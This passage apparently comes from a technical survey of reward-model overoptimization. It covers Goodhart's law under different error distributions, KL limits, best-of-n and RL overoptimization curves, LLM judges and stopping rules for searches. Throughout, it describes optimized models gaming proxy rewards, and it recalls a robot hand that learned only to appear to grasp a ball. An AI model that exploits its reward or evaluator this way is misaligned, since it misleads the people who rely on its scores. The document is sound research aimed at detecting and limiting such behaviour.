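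El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze the case where errors are independent and true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, expected true value levels off as the search becomes more selective, at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls sharply to 0.5, the average for an unselected candidate. They have no proof for log-normal errors, but in their numerical results expected true value rises, falls, and then rises past its earlier peak. They warn that the computation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors.

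The tail of true value matters too. If true value also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, extreme scores mostly come from candidates whose true value is extreme, and the proxy gets better as selection tightens. If the error has the heavier tail, the proxy eventually gets worse, but this can happen late. In one example, it starts only when selection reaches about the top one in four million.

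El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for cases where selecting too hard on the proxy lowers true quality. If the proxy's correlation with true value is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not work in every case. In the exploit example, where the correlation is 0.99, it would stop the search after about seven draws, although true quality peaks near 390. With normal errors, searching longer does not lower true quality, so the limit is unnecessary.

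The names for these outcomes have changed, which makes the papers easy to misread. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify by the correlation among top scorers, so Goodhart's law is "weak" if it goes to about zero and "strong" if it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider where true value ends up:

- With no Goodhart effect, true value approaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative.
- In the benign case, true value approaches its maximum although the correlation vanishes.
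- In the weak case, true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong case, true value falls to its minimum.

The power-law fall back to 0.5 is called strong in the 2024 terminology but weak in the 2025 terminology. The exponential plateau is called weak in both. The 2025 label "weak" therefore covers both the plateau, where a team could safely leave the search running, and the fall, where it should have stopped.

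### What a limit on KL divergence can prevent

A team might stop when the system has moved a certain number of nats from its starting version, rather than after a certain number of candidates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this rule can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

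Their construction moves a little probability from ordinary outputs to outputs with very large errors. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A system that gives 1 percent of its output to errors above 1,000 raises its average proxy score by about 15, with a KL of about 0.15 nats. Giving 0.01 percent to errors above 100,000 raises the average score by the same amount, with a KL of only 0.0024 nats. Putting smaller shares of output on even larger errors can therefore produce any average score with almost no KL. If the errors were instead exponential with mean 1, either change would raise the score by about 10, with a KL of about 10 nats.

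If true value is light-tailed, a system with a small KL divergence from its starting point can't have gained much true value. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that the proxy score can grow without limit while true value is no better than at the start, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. They get a similar result for selecting candidates that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the original average.

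If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, then relaxing the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit. The form of the optimal policy suggests why. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each output by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since the score U is the sum of true value V and error X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the search improves true value exactly as if the reward were V alone, and the errors only inflate the score.

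The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist within a small KL limit, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues think KL would more likely grow during training, and that true value might grow with it. They tested two open reward models for heavy tails. On language model outputs, the larger model's scores were roughly normal. On random tokens, the results were ambiguous for one model and roughly normal for the other. An adversarial search found text with unusually high scores, but the text was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL. Doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

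Gao and colleagues measured a fall in true quality with their own reward models, which should not have happened if errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors aren't independent of true quality, although they allow that those reward models might have had heavier tails.

### Errors that depend on quality

Dependence between error and true value can cause problems even when the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal. Candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get an exact score. Kwa and colleagues report that expected true value goes to 0 as the selection threshold rises. It actually goes to 1, because a candidate near the top of the noisy range needs a smaller error to reach any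 given score. Their point still holds, since expected true value can't grow without limit. It also doesn't rise steadily to 1. It is about 0.74 among candidates that score at least 1, 0.32 among those that score at least 4, and 0.57 among those that score at least 10.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case where the candidates with the lowest true value tend to get the largest errors. True value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law. As selection tightens, the true value of the selected candidates goes to zero. The final decline is faster when the error has a thinner tail, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors suggest.

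The fall in true quality can also be very abrupt. If errors are at least 1 and their density falls as x⁻⁵, expected true value is about 5.6 among the one in 4,400 candidates that score above 10, but about 0.02 among the one in 160,000 that score above 20. A team that checked its results at the first threshold would have good reason to continue searching.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that expected true value can go to minus infinity even if errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. This happens because the search ends up favouring whichever level has the thickest tail of errors.

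El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect, but its correlation with real satisfaction was still 0.8. Out of 100,000 settings, the best had a real satisfaction of 56,539, while the one with the highest measured score had 986. They don't consider the simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how a test on fixed data can miss changes that an algorithm causes after release.

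### How many times a curve can turn

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods in which one setting, such as the n in best-of-n, controls how strongly selection favours high proxy scores. The paper distinguishes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. In its account, the pattern depends on how true quality changes with proxy rank at the bottom and top of the ranking. For example, if higher-ranked outputs are better near the bottom but worse near the top, true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger.

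These conditions apply to the whole ranking by proxy score, but a search starts with one random draw, not at the bottom. Suppose true quality rises up to the tenth percentile of proxy score and falls after that. This meets the condition for a peak, but best-of-n gets worse from the second draw because a single random candidate is already past the peak.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim, wrongly, that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose true quality is 1 for candidates between the 60th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others. Expected true quality is then 0.30 with one draw, 0.53 with four, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with the number of draws, n.

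If true quality rises with proxy rank up to some point and then falls, true quality under best-of-n has at most one peak as n grows. The exploit example meets this condition. A team that can't rule out a second region of high true quality near the top of the proxy ranking doesn't know whether a confirmed fall in quality is permanent.

### Leaving something out of the score

Optimizing a proxy can make true quality fall even when the proxy is accurate about everything it measures. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), the agent's reward covers only some of the attributes that people care about. The fall occurs when the measured and unmeasured attributes compete for resources.

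Suppose a support assistant can spend up to 8 units of effort per reply on accuracy and courtesy, and a reply's value is the square root of the accuracy effort plus the square root of the courtesy effort. The judge scores only accuracy. The assistant starts with 1 unit on accuracy and 4 on courtesy, leaving 3 unused.

| Accuracy | Courtesy | Unused | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |
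| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.86 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |

The search uses the spare effort first and takes effort away from courtesy only when that runs out. This is much like the bend in the path that Karwowski and colleagues describe, with the effort limit as the face that the search runs into. If effort were unlimited, true value would keep rising even though the judge ignored courtesy. Here the team might anticipate the turn without measuring quality, by watching for when replies reach their limit on length or time.

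### Is any proxy safe to optimize fully?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A search with such a proxy would never need to stop early. They prove this condition is extremely strong, because both expected values are linear in the occupancy measure. If two linear rewards point in different directions, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

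*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorems and corrects one. On any set of policies that contains an open region, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. On a finite set, as long as the visit counts don't all lie on one line, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that isn't merely a copy of it. For example, if four pipelines have true values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2 would be unhackable. The second result better fits a team with a fixed list of pipelines, but the team would need to know a good deal about the true ranking to recognize such a proxy.

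A hackable proxy doesn't imply that true quality will peak, either. Independent normal noise in the proxy puts many pairs of candidates in the wrong order, but it never causes a peak.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain if a very capable agent is to optimize it fully without catastrophe. Their lower bound is

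bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V₀)

Here p is the largest expected chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. V† is the threshold for safe performance. V₀ is roughly the performance from optimizing an arbitrary, unrelated reward (its mean plus half a standard deviation). D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins with those chances of landing heads.

If p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and V₀ is 0.01, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that real cases need far more data, since describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem doesn't establish those quantities. It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they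 still treat each group as independent of the rest.

The same paper contains the most direct theoretical support for stopping early, a result called Goldilocks' Law. Under this law, however few bits the designers can communicate, there is some proxy that, with a limited amount of optimization pressure, leads to a better result than the best policy chosen without any information, as long as some of those uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. But the law doesn't show how to find the right amount of pressure, and it doesn't guarantee that optimizing a proxy the team already has will improve true quality at all.

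### Why distance can't rank the risks

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this that covers training, best-of-n and prompt search.

Let the gap g be the expected proxy score minus the expected true quality, on the same scale. If some known function of KL divergence limits the gap at every distance, then a limit on distance also limits the gap. When the error on any single output lies in a range of width M, a standard inequality gives

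|g(new) − g(old)| ≤ M · √(KL/2)

This bound is loose. Choosing the better of two candidates can move the system 0.19 nats from its starting version, which allows the gap to change by up to 0.31M. The bound guarantees a change below 0.1M only if the system stays within 0.02 nats of that version.

Wahi's counterexample shows that an upper limit on the gap doesn't determine its actual size. A system has three equally likely outputs, all worth nothing, and the proxy gives 1 point to the second and 0 to the others, so the gap is 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the system 0.28 nats and reduces the gap to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, but increases the gap to 0.40, which means more exploitation.

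Where a proxy's errors fall also changes the stopping point, even if the system and method stay the same. In another of Wahi's examples, a system has five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. If the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n reaches a true quality of 0.68 at eight draws and eventually falls to 0.10. If it instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, taking just two draws lowers true quality to 0.18.

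Wahi proves that if method B can produce every system that method A can, the worst gap available to B is at least as large as A's. This doesn't determine which method would reach its worst case first. In prompt searches, limiting edits also does not limit KL, because one new line in a prompt may change nearly every output, while a long addition may change hardly any.

### When stopping is useless, useful or too late

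Sorted by what a team could gain from stopping, the cases look like this.

| Kind of error | Effect of more search on true quality | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | Keeps rising | Useless, apart from saving money |
| Independent exponential noise, bounded true value | Rises to a plateau | Useless for quality |
| Independent power-law noise, bounded true value | Rises, then returns to the original average | Useful |
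| Rare exploits | Rises, then falls | Useful, at a point set by their frequency |
| An unmeasured attribute that shares a limited resource | Can rise until the spare resource runs out, then fall | Useful |
| Largest errors on the worst candidates | Can collapse suddenly | Useful only before the collapse |
| Overrated outputs that are already common | Can fall from the second draw | Too late once the search begins |

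A team can't tell which row it is in from the proxy scores alone. Suppose a search has normal noise, and the true value of the top 0.01 percent of scorers is changed to −5 while every proxy score stays the same. Best-of-n still returns the same winners with the same scores at every n, but the team should now stop after hundreds of draws, whereas in the original search it should continue. A stopping rule that uses only proxy scores must give the same answer in both cases, so the team has to assume something about the errors or measure some true quality.

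## Experiments that measured the turning point against a known standard

Researchers can study the turning point without knowing what people really want by picking one evaluator, called the gold standard, and treating its scores as true quality. They run a search against a weaker proxy, score each stage with the gold standard, and look for the stage with the highest gold score. If that peak came at a predictable point, later teams could set a search budget in advance and stop when it ran out, without measuring true quality themselves.

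### A reward model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that later studies build on. It dates from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 family, so its numbers may not carry over to current systems. Tracing a whole curve with human raters would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold standard picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
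2. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these choices. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a language model against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the results with the gold standard.

The proxies learned from the gold standard's labels, so they went wrong mainly because they were too small or had too little data to imitate it. The design leaves out errors in the labels themselves. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier project in which people rated a robot hand, and the hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If human raters make such mistakes in a real search, they add overoptimization that these curves don't include.

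### Two curves and their peaks

The gold score turned out to follow a simple curve when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's score set to zero, the two fitted forms are

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast true quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Both come from fitting the curve to gold scores.

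The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (The value α/(2β) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though one chart caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. According to the paper, the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

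Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. This is much better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they already had. But the test covered only a small additional range of d, because increasing n 60-fold raised d only from about 2.4 to about 3.2.

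They had no such success with the proxy scores. A straight line in d looked about right for best-of-n but predicted poorly, and they left the proxy scores to future work. That's unfortunate for anyone hoping to set a stopping point from the proxy, since the proxy curve is the only one a team can see.

### What a wrong estimate costs

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. A searcher who underestimates β by a factor of two, at 0.1, expects a peak gain of 2.5 at d = 5, but the actual gain there is 5 × (1 − 0.2 × 5) = 0. A searcher who overestimates β by the same factor, at 0.4, stops at d = 1.25 and still gets a gain of 0.94, about three quarters of the maximum.

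The same comparison works for any α and β. The table shows how much of the peak gain a search keeps if it stops too early or too late.

| Stopping distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

So a team that is unsure of the peak should aim short of it.

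For best-of-n, though, distance makes the risk of overshooting look greater than it is. In the example, the peak at d = 2.5 corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. Drawing only 100 gives a gain of 1.18, and drawing 60,000 gives 1.16, so the exact stopping point hardly matters within that range. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion candidates, so no one is going to overshoot that far by accident.

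Overshooting the peak is easier with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training for twice as long roughly doubles d. The peak is also more sensitive to β, which appears inside an exponential. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5. Someone who underestimates β by 20 percent will stop at 8.4 and lose about 30 percent of the peak gain. With best-of-n, the same error in β loses about 6 percent.

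### What moves the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger proxies gave higher peaks and smaller declines, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. This regularity makes a preset budget seem possible, because a lab that has measured a few small proxies could predict the peak for a larger one.

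More training data for the proxy also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many new comparisons improved it a lot.

The size of the language model under optimization made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that a budget chosen for one model will work for another.

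They also tested a common safeguard, a penalty that subtracts some multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training. It worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, but the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Choosing the penalty's strength therefore amounts to choosing where to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

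A smaller and more recent study, *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), only partly fits these results. Abahana trained models about the size of GPT-2 and compared their answers to each prompt at successive checkpoints. He counted a case of reward hacking whenever the reward model's score rose while an LLM judge's score fell. This happened in 14.5 percent of comparisons without a KL penalty, 0.8 percent at penalty strengths of 0.005 and 0.01, and 9.4 percent at 0.03, the strongest penalty. The 9.4 percent figure comes from only 12 cases out of 128, and the judge gave single ratings from 1 to 10, so some of it may be noise. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a stronger penalty always means less hacking.

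All these curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about tornadoes and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.55. No single n was right for that riddle, though one might be right for the average. Abahana found a related problem in 3 of 12 settings, where individual prompts showed reward hacking between checkpoints but the averages did not.

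### The same hump without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train a language model without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting model. Because there is no separate proxy to exploit, one might expect these methods to avoid overoptimization.

Direct alignment algorithms don't avoid overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 served as the gold standard by comparing the models' summaries with ones from the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting points, their win rates rose and then fell. Under loose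 penalties, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the training data, which is probably too early for someone watching for ordinary overfitting to have been worried.

The smallest models began to decline almost immediately, while the largest, trained with a method called IPO, declined little or not at all. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, because in these methods the language model is also its own reward model, so a larger model is better in both roles.

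The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The two curves are hard to tell apart near a peak, but at three times the peak distance, one gives a loss ten times as large as the other. A fitted curve can therefore help to locate a peak within the measured range, but isn't much use for estimating the loss further out.

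Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether training statistics could reveal the peak. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences was clearly related to its win rate. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline. So these methods need a stopping point as much as reinforcement learning does, and the training statistics don't show where it is.

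### How much data a budget needs

A proxy that has learned from more comparisons should withstand more optimization, but the 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for how much more. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. The best achievable gain, they argue, grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget in nats.

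The formula comes from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Each limit has an intuitive explanation. The best of n normal draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and a system that stays within K nats of its starting point can do little better than pick the best of e^K draws. Separately, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The system has learned nothing about the rest, so it can't do better than to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M.

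On this account, the predicted gain grows slowly as data is added. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, which with p = 1 multiplies the predicted gain by only about 1.4. That factor would be larger if p were small, but p is a theoretical quantity that no one has measured.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its preference labels, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Returns to data clearly diminish fast, but the square root is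 less certain, because plain log M explained 99.0 percent and a statistical test couldn't separate the two. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root.

The paper recommends a KL budget that grows in step with log(pM). It argues that a smaller budget would miss possible improvement and a larger one would risk overoptimization. This is the closest the literature comes to a budget that a team could calculate before starting, but the theorem supports only the claim about smaller budgets. It puts an upper bound on the gain, which doesn't imply that quality falls once the search reaches that bound. In the construction that the paper uses to show that the bound is nearly attainable, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Further optimization against such a proxy can stop helping, but it never makes true quality worse on average.

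The experiments don't fill this gap either, because they show how high the peaks are but not whether they lie near log(pM) nats. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget would be about 12.6 nats, or about 800,000 candidates per prompt, but the experiments stopped at 8,192 candidates, or 8 nats. Aouad and colleagues also located every peak by looking at the gold scores, which a team that needed the formula wouldn't have.

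### Newer judges and missing peaks

The reward models in these studies output a number, but many current systems use an LLM judge that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning about it. In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov repeated the experiment with such judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard for short stories. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts and used those judges' preferences to train language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with a version of DPO that keeps generating new answers.

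When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, larger language models peaked sooner. The model with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and the one with 4 billion around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. A preset number of steps that suited a smaller model would therefore have been far too many for a larger successor. Gao and colleagues found a different pattern, although they measured KL rather than steps. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger models reached higher gold ratings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

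Raychev and colleagues compared a reasoning judge that had learned from the gold standard with an untrained one. The language model that used the trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, where the model that used the untrained judge had 542. A team that compared the two runs only at the end would have picked the worse judge.

Raychev and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model, using a verdict-only judge. The loosest setting gave the best results, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strictest in the main comparison. A cautious limit on this movement would have lost most of the improvement. The records of KL divergence from the starting model had been smoothed, and the researchers say they can't identify a safe threshold from them.

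Their gold standard is questionable. It agreed with the votes of Reddit users on 79 percent of held-out story pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, before any optimization. In one of the best-rated configurations, 94 percent of the language model's stories began with the same line. A human reader who saw more than a few of them would presumably have objected. When a different, larger judge compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training, it preferred the supposedly better ones in only 42 of 80 cases. A peak may sometimes appear late, or not at all, because the gold standard misses the same flaws as the proxy.

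Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, because the gold standard can be actual correctness. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used such tasks to measure how often best-of-n selection starts to lose correctness as n grows. It covered 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per prompt, across mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. Only one combination had a statistically clear peak followed by a fall. In that case, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on a coding benchmark, correctness was highest with 2 candidates and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three other reward models on the same benchmark, picking the top scorer reduced correctness from the second candidate on, so the best budget was a single answer.

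Peaks were therefore rare, at least within 32 candidates. That is about 2.5 nats, much less than the 10 that Gao and colleagues explored, so more of these curves might have turned down with more candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that testing a finite set of candidates cannot rule out a fall in a larger set.

Another experiment kept the answers and the reward model fixed and changed only the reward model's input. Given both the mathematics problem and the answer, a reward model called Tulu-3 8B did best with 64 candidates and had no clear decline by 256. Given the answer alone, it did best with 4 and then lost 6 percentage points. Hiding the problem but keeping the usual format didn't reproduce the decline, so the formatting of the input may have been partly responsible. The shift in the best number of candidates seems hard to predict from the reward model's size or the amount of its training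 data.

A fixed budget is more practical when correctness labels are available. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled prompts to detect harmful combinations and choose a cap on n, then tested the cap on the other half. Compared with always drawing 32 samples, correctness rose by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points across the six that looked harmful. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best setting for best-of-n and similar methods, but it also takes true scores as input.

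Changing how the search selects its winner can make n matter less. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that approximates a random choice among the outputs scoring above some threshold, instead of taking the top scorer. The paper reports that performance with this variant doesn't fall as n grows. The variant has a parameter that controls how selective it is, so the team has to choose that value instead of n.

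### Could a pipeline search use a preset budget?

A team that sets a search budget in advance needs a unit it can count and a limit that also applies to later searches. KL divergence is a poor unit for most pipeline searches because it isn't comparable across search methods and has no ready formula when a search edits prompts or code.

For a change to one prompt, KL can at least be estimated from sampled answers if the model's probabilities are available. The result can be hard to interpret, because small differences add up over a long answer. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant slightly more formal and adds an average of 0.05 nats per token (a token is a word or part of one). Over a 300-token reply, that comes to 15 nats, more than best-of-60,000 produces, although the change may be harmless.

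If the pipeline has several steps, the team would have to add up the KL of every intermediate output. The total is an upper bound on how far the final answers have moved, but it could be much larger than the actual shift. And if a new tool or ordinary code lets the pipeline produce outputs the old one never would, KL is infinite, as is χ², so the change would exceed any budget in nats, however useful it was.

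Counting candidates is easier, but the same count can allow far more optimization in one search than in another. The formula for best-of-n assumes that every candidate comes independently from the same starting system. Choosing the best of 100 such candidates moves the system by at most 3.6 nats. An outer loop that runs ten rounds, tries ten variations of the current winner in each and keeps the best also tries 100 candidates. But each round can add 1.4 nats, measured against a loop that picks its winners at random, so the total can reach 14 nats.

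The most realistic option is to stop after a set number of rounds, based on an earlier search. A team would run one search well past the point where it would normally stop, have experts grade versions saved along the way, and find the round with the best grade. Later searches of the same kind would stop somewhat before that round, since stopping halfway to the peak still keeps 75 to 85 percent of the gain under the fitted curves. No one has tested whether those curves describe pipeline searches, but their general shape, flat near the peak and steep well beyond it, makes stopping before the peak a sensible default.

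The harder requirement is that the later searches be of the same kind. A larger judge or a different input format for the same judge can move the peak. A stronger underlying model might move it too, and companies replace their models several times a year. After any of these changes, the old number is a guess until someone grades another full search.

The starting point has to be the same as well. Suppose a company allows 20 rounds per search, searches every three months, and begins each time from the previous winner. Each search stays within its budget, but after a year the pipeline has had 80 rounds of optimization against the same judge. Unless the company has improved the judge with new evidence of true quality, all 80 rounds should count towards one budget.

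## Deciding when to stop from a few checks of true quality

A team doesn't need a budget from an earlier search if it can measure the true quality of even a few versions of its current pipeline. Experts might grade a sample of conversations every few rounds, or the company might learn a month later which customers had to call back. These checks are too slow and expensive to guide every step of a search, but they may be enough to tell roughly when to stop.

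### Stopping at a proxy score

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use occasional checks to find what they call a proxy point. This is the value of a proxy score beyond which raising it further lowers true quality. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two automatic scores as rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line a person actually wrote, and the intent score checks whether the reply does the same kind of thing, such as asking a question. An average of six other text metrics, three for word overlap and three for variety, stood in for true quality. They located the proxy points in four steps:

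1. They trained five models to maximize METEOR alone and five to maximize intent alone, with no KL penalty.
2. They recorded both scores and the evaluation score at intervals during training.
3. They fitted a smooth surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two proxy scores, leaving out regions with little data.
4. They took the highest point on that surface, and set the thresholds at about 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

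Training then continues with a weight on each reward that rises when the score is below its proxy point and falls, below zero if necessary, when the score is above it. The training objective also keeps the model as close as possible to its starting version. The separate weights let one score level off while the other is still improving, which early stopping doesn't allow. *The Perfect Blend*, a paper on training one model for many tasks, calls a uniform stopping point impractical because each reward model may have its own flaws.

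This method had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of a variant that treats the proxy points as minimums. Ordinary training did worse, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had chosen its fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also less stable when run three times as long. Lowering the thresholds by 10 percent made performance level off too early, and raising them by 10 percent led to overoptimization. Ten percent is a large error here because it covers much of the range over which the intent score moved.

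Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, so the researchers also tried to find them in a single run. They started with three pairs of thresholds, trained the model to each pair and checked its evaluation score. The program then replaced the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeated the process. This standard search method, called Nelder–Mead, got good results with much less computation. But the range of achievable thresholds was small, so one of the first three pairs may already have been reasonable.

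Moskovitz and colleagues chose their evaluation metrics so that Goodhart's law would appear, and say they weren't trying to model human preferences. Their experiments show that thresholds can help when there is a peak in true quality, but not how often real projects have one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later located a proxy point for a learned reward model several times and used the most conservative result.

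For the support company, a proxy point would be a judge rating at which to stop the search, such as 85 out of 100. This may be a better guide than a KL limit, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning behaved more alike when true quality was plotted against the proxy score. But one search might reach 85 by solving more problems and another by padding its answers, in which case a threshold from the first would be no use in the second.

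### How many judgments a check needs

Moskovitz and colleagues could compute their evaluation score cheaply. Expert grades cost much more, so a team will usually have only a sample of them, and sampling error becomes a problem again. To detect a fall in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, a team needs about this many judgments of each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

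The 1.96 sets the chance of declaring a difference when there is none at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80 percent (called 80 percent power).

| Fall in success rate | Judgments per version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% to 58% | 9,490 |

With only 200 judgments per version, the team would detect the five-point fall about 17 percent of the time. The check would most likely show no significant change, even when the search is already lowering true quality.

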